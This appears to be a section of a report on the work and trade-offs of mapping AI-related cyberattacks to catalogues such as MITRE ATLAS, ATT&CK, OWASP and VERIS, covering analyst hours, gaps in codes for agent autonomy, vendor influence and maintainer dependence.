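The time analysts need is easier to estimate. Suppose a team maps 200 attacks a year at an hour each, and a second person maps a tenth of them separately. The team also trains four analysts for two days each and spends 29 hours on upkeep every quarter. The upkeep figure comes from the review budget for 500 mappings, and the other figures are assumptions.

| Work | Hours per year |
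|---|---|
| Mapping 200 attacks | 200 |
| Second mapping of 20 attacks | 20 |
| Training | 64 |
| Upkeep | 116 |
| Total | 400 |

That is roughly a quarter of one analyst's working year. Mapping the attacks to another catalogue, at 20 minutes per attack, would add 67 hours, not counting training or upkeep.

Mapping the same observations to several frameworks may reveal little. Elzer and colleagues found 14 of 16 ATLAS tactics, nine of the ten categories in the OWASP list for language models, and all five classes in an academic taxonomy of attacks on agents. Each result supports the same conclusion, that attackers tried many kinds of attack. Reporting technique codes and counts for ATLAS alone would probably have been a better use of the time.

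If nobody outside the team will read an incident record and no software will search it, a clear description of the attacker's actions may be enough without ATLAS or OWASP identifiers. The team can add them later if it keeps the evidence.

### Behaviour without a code

All 13,873 of Anthropic's observations fitted an ATT&CK category, but Guru and colleagues say that ATT&CK had no codes for what made the most dangerous attackers different, such as an AI agent choosing its next move or running a whole sequence of attack stages without a person. A dataset can therefore be completely mapped and still leave out the most important fact about an attack. Someone who read only the list of 30 techniques GTG-1002 used would have thought it a fairly ordinary attacker.

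This is partly because catalogues usually take time to add new behaviour. ATT&CK v20 adds some AI-focused techniques, so anyone who repeats the claim should check that release first.

Guru and colleagues want ATT&CK to add categories that cut across its techniques, and Anthropic is discussing the idea with MITRE. The need is real, but a separate field for the degree of autonomy may meet it better than new technique codes. A technique describes what an attacker does, while autonomy concerns who or what decides to do it, so an agent and a person can steal a password in the same way. A separate field would work with every existing technique and wouldn't change how anyone counts them.

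Anthropic's role in these discussions also shows how a company can influence a catalogue. Anthropic has data on the misuse of its models that outsiders can't collect, so MITRE has good reason to listen. But the examples come only from Anthropic's products, and Anthropic also designed the score that identified the most dangerous attackers. Data from other AI developers would show whether the proposed categories are useful more widely.

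Security vendors have a different interest, because they sell products for the gaps that studies find. Iyer and colleagues work at the security vendor Palo Alto Networks. Their affiliation doesn't make the untested row in their matrix less real, and others can check the taxonomy and benchmark mappings, which they have published.

### One catalogue or several

The simplest way to reduce the work of mapping would be to use a single catalogue. Analysts would learn one set of definitions, map each attack once, and avoid the errors that come from translating codes with a crosswalk. Verizon could easily combine Anthropic's data with data on known malware because it had ATT&CK codes for both.

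The argument for several catalogues is that their users need different information. Verizon itself uses another vocabulary, VERIS, for the breach data it receives from almost a hundred contributors. VERIS includes accidents and physical events, so it can record an employee leaving sensitive documents in an aeroplane seat pocket. ATT&CK has no technique for that because it involves no attacker. Contributors also often lack the details needed to choose a precise technique, and Verizon can use VERIS to record those incidents in broader terms.

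Thoughtworks likewise sees ATLAS as a complement to ATT&CK and security control frameworks, not a replacement. A single catalogue that covered attacks, accidents, software faults and controls would be very large, and each user would ignore most of it. Its maintainers would also have to agree on every change, so new attacks could take longer to add.

Several catalogues are easier to justify when each covers a different kind of thing. Two catalogues of attacker techniques for the same systems mostly duplicate work. ATLAS and ATT&CK are moving toward that overlap as MITRE adds AI techniques to ATT&CK, though MITRE maintains both and can link their entries.

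A team can choose one catalogue as its main record without waiting for the catalogues to merge. The choice is usually ATLAS for attacks on AI systems or ATT&CK for attacks that merely use AI. The team can then add other codes only when a particular reader needs them.

### Dependence on maintainers and funders

A widely used catalogue can also become a single point of failure. Security teams around the world use CVE numbers to identify software flaws. In April 2025, MITRE warned that its US government contract to run the CVE programme was about to expire, and CISA extended it only at the last moment.

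An interruption to ATLAS would do less immediate damage than one to the CVE programme, which has to issue numbers for new flaws every day because vendors and customers need them to coordinate repairs. ATLAS techniques change monthly, and defenders can block an attack that has no technique code. The existing data would also remain available, since MITRE publishes the file and other organisations keep copies.

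If MITRE stopped updating ATLAS, the longer-term problem would be new attacks. Companies would probably create their own codes for them, and two reports on the same method might no longer match. OWASP depends more on volunteers than on a single contract, so one funding decision would affect its lists less, but its projects can also slow down when a few active people leave.

Saved copies of each release and clearly marked local codes already help with routine updates. They would also make it much easier to match the old codes to the new ones if another organisation took over the catalogue.
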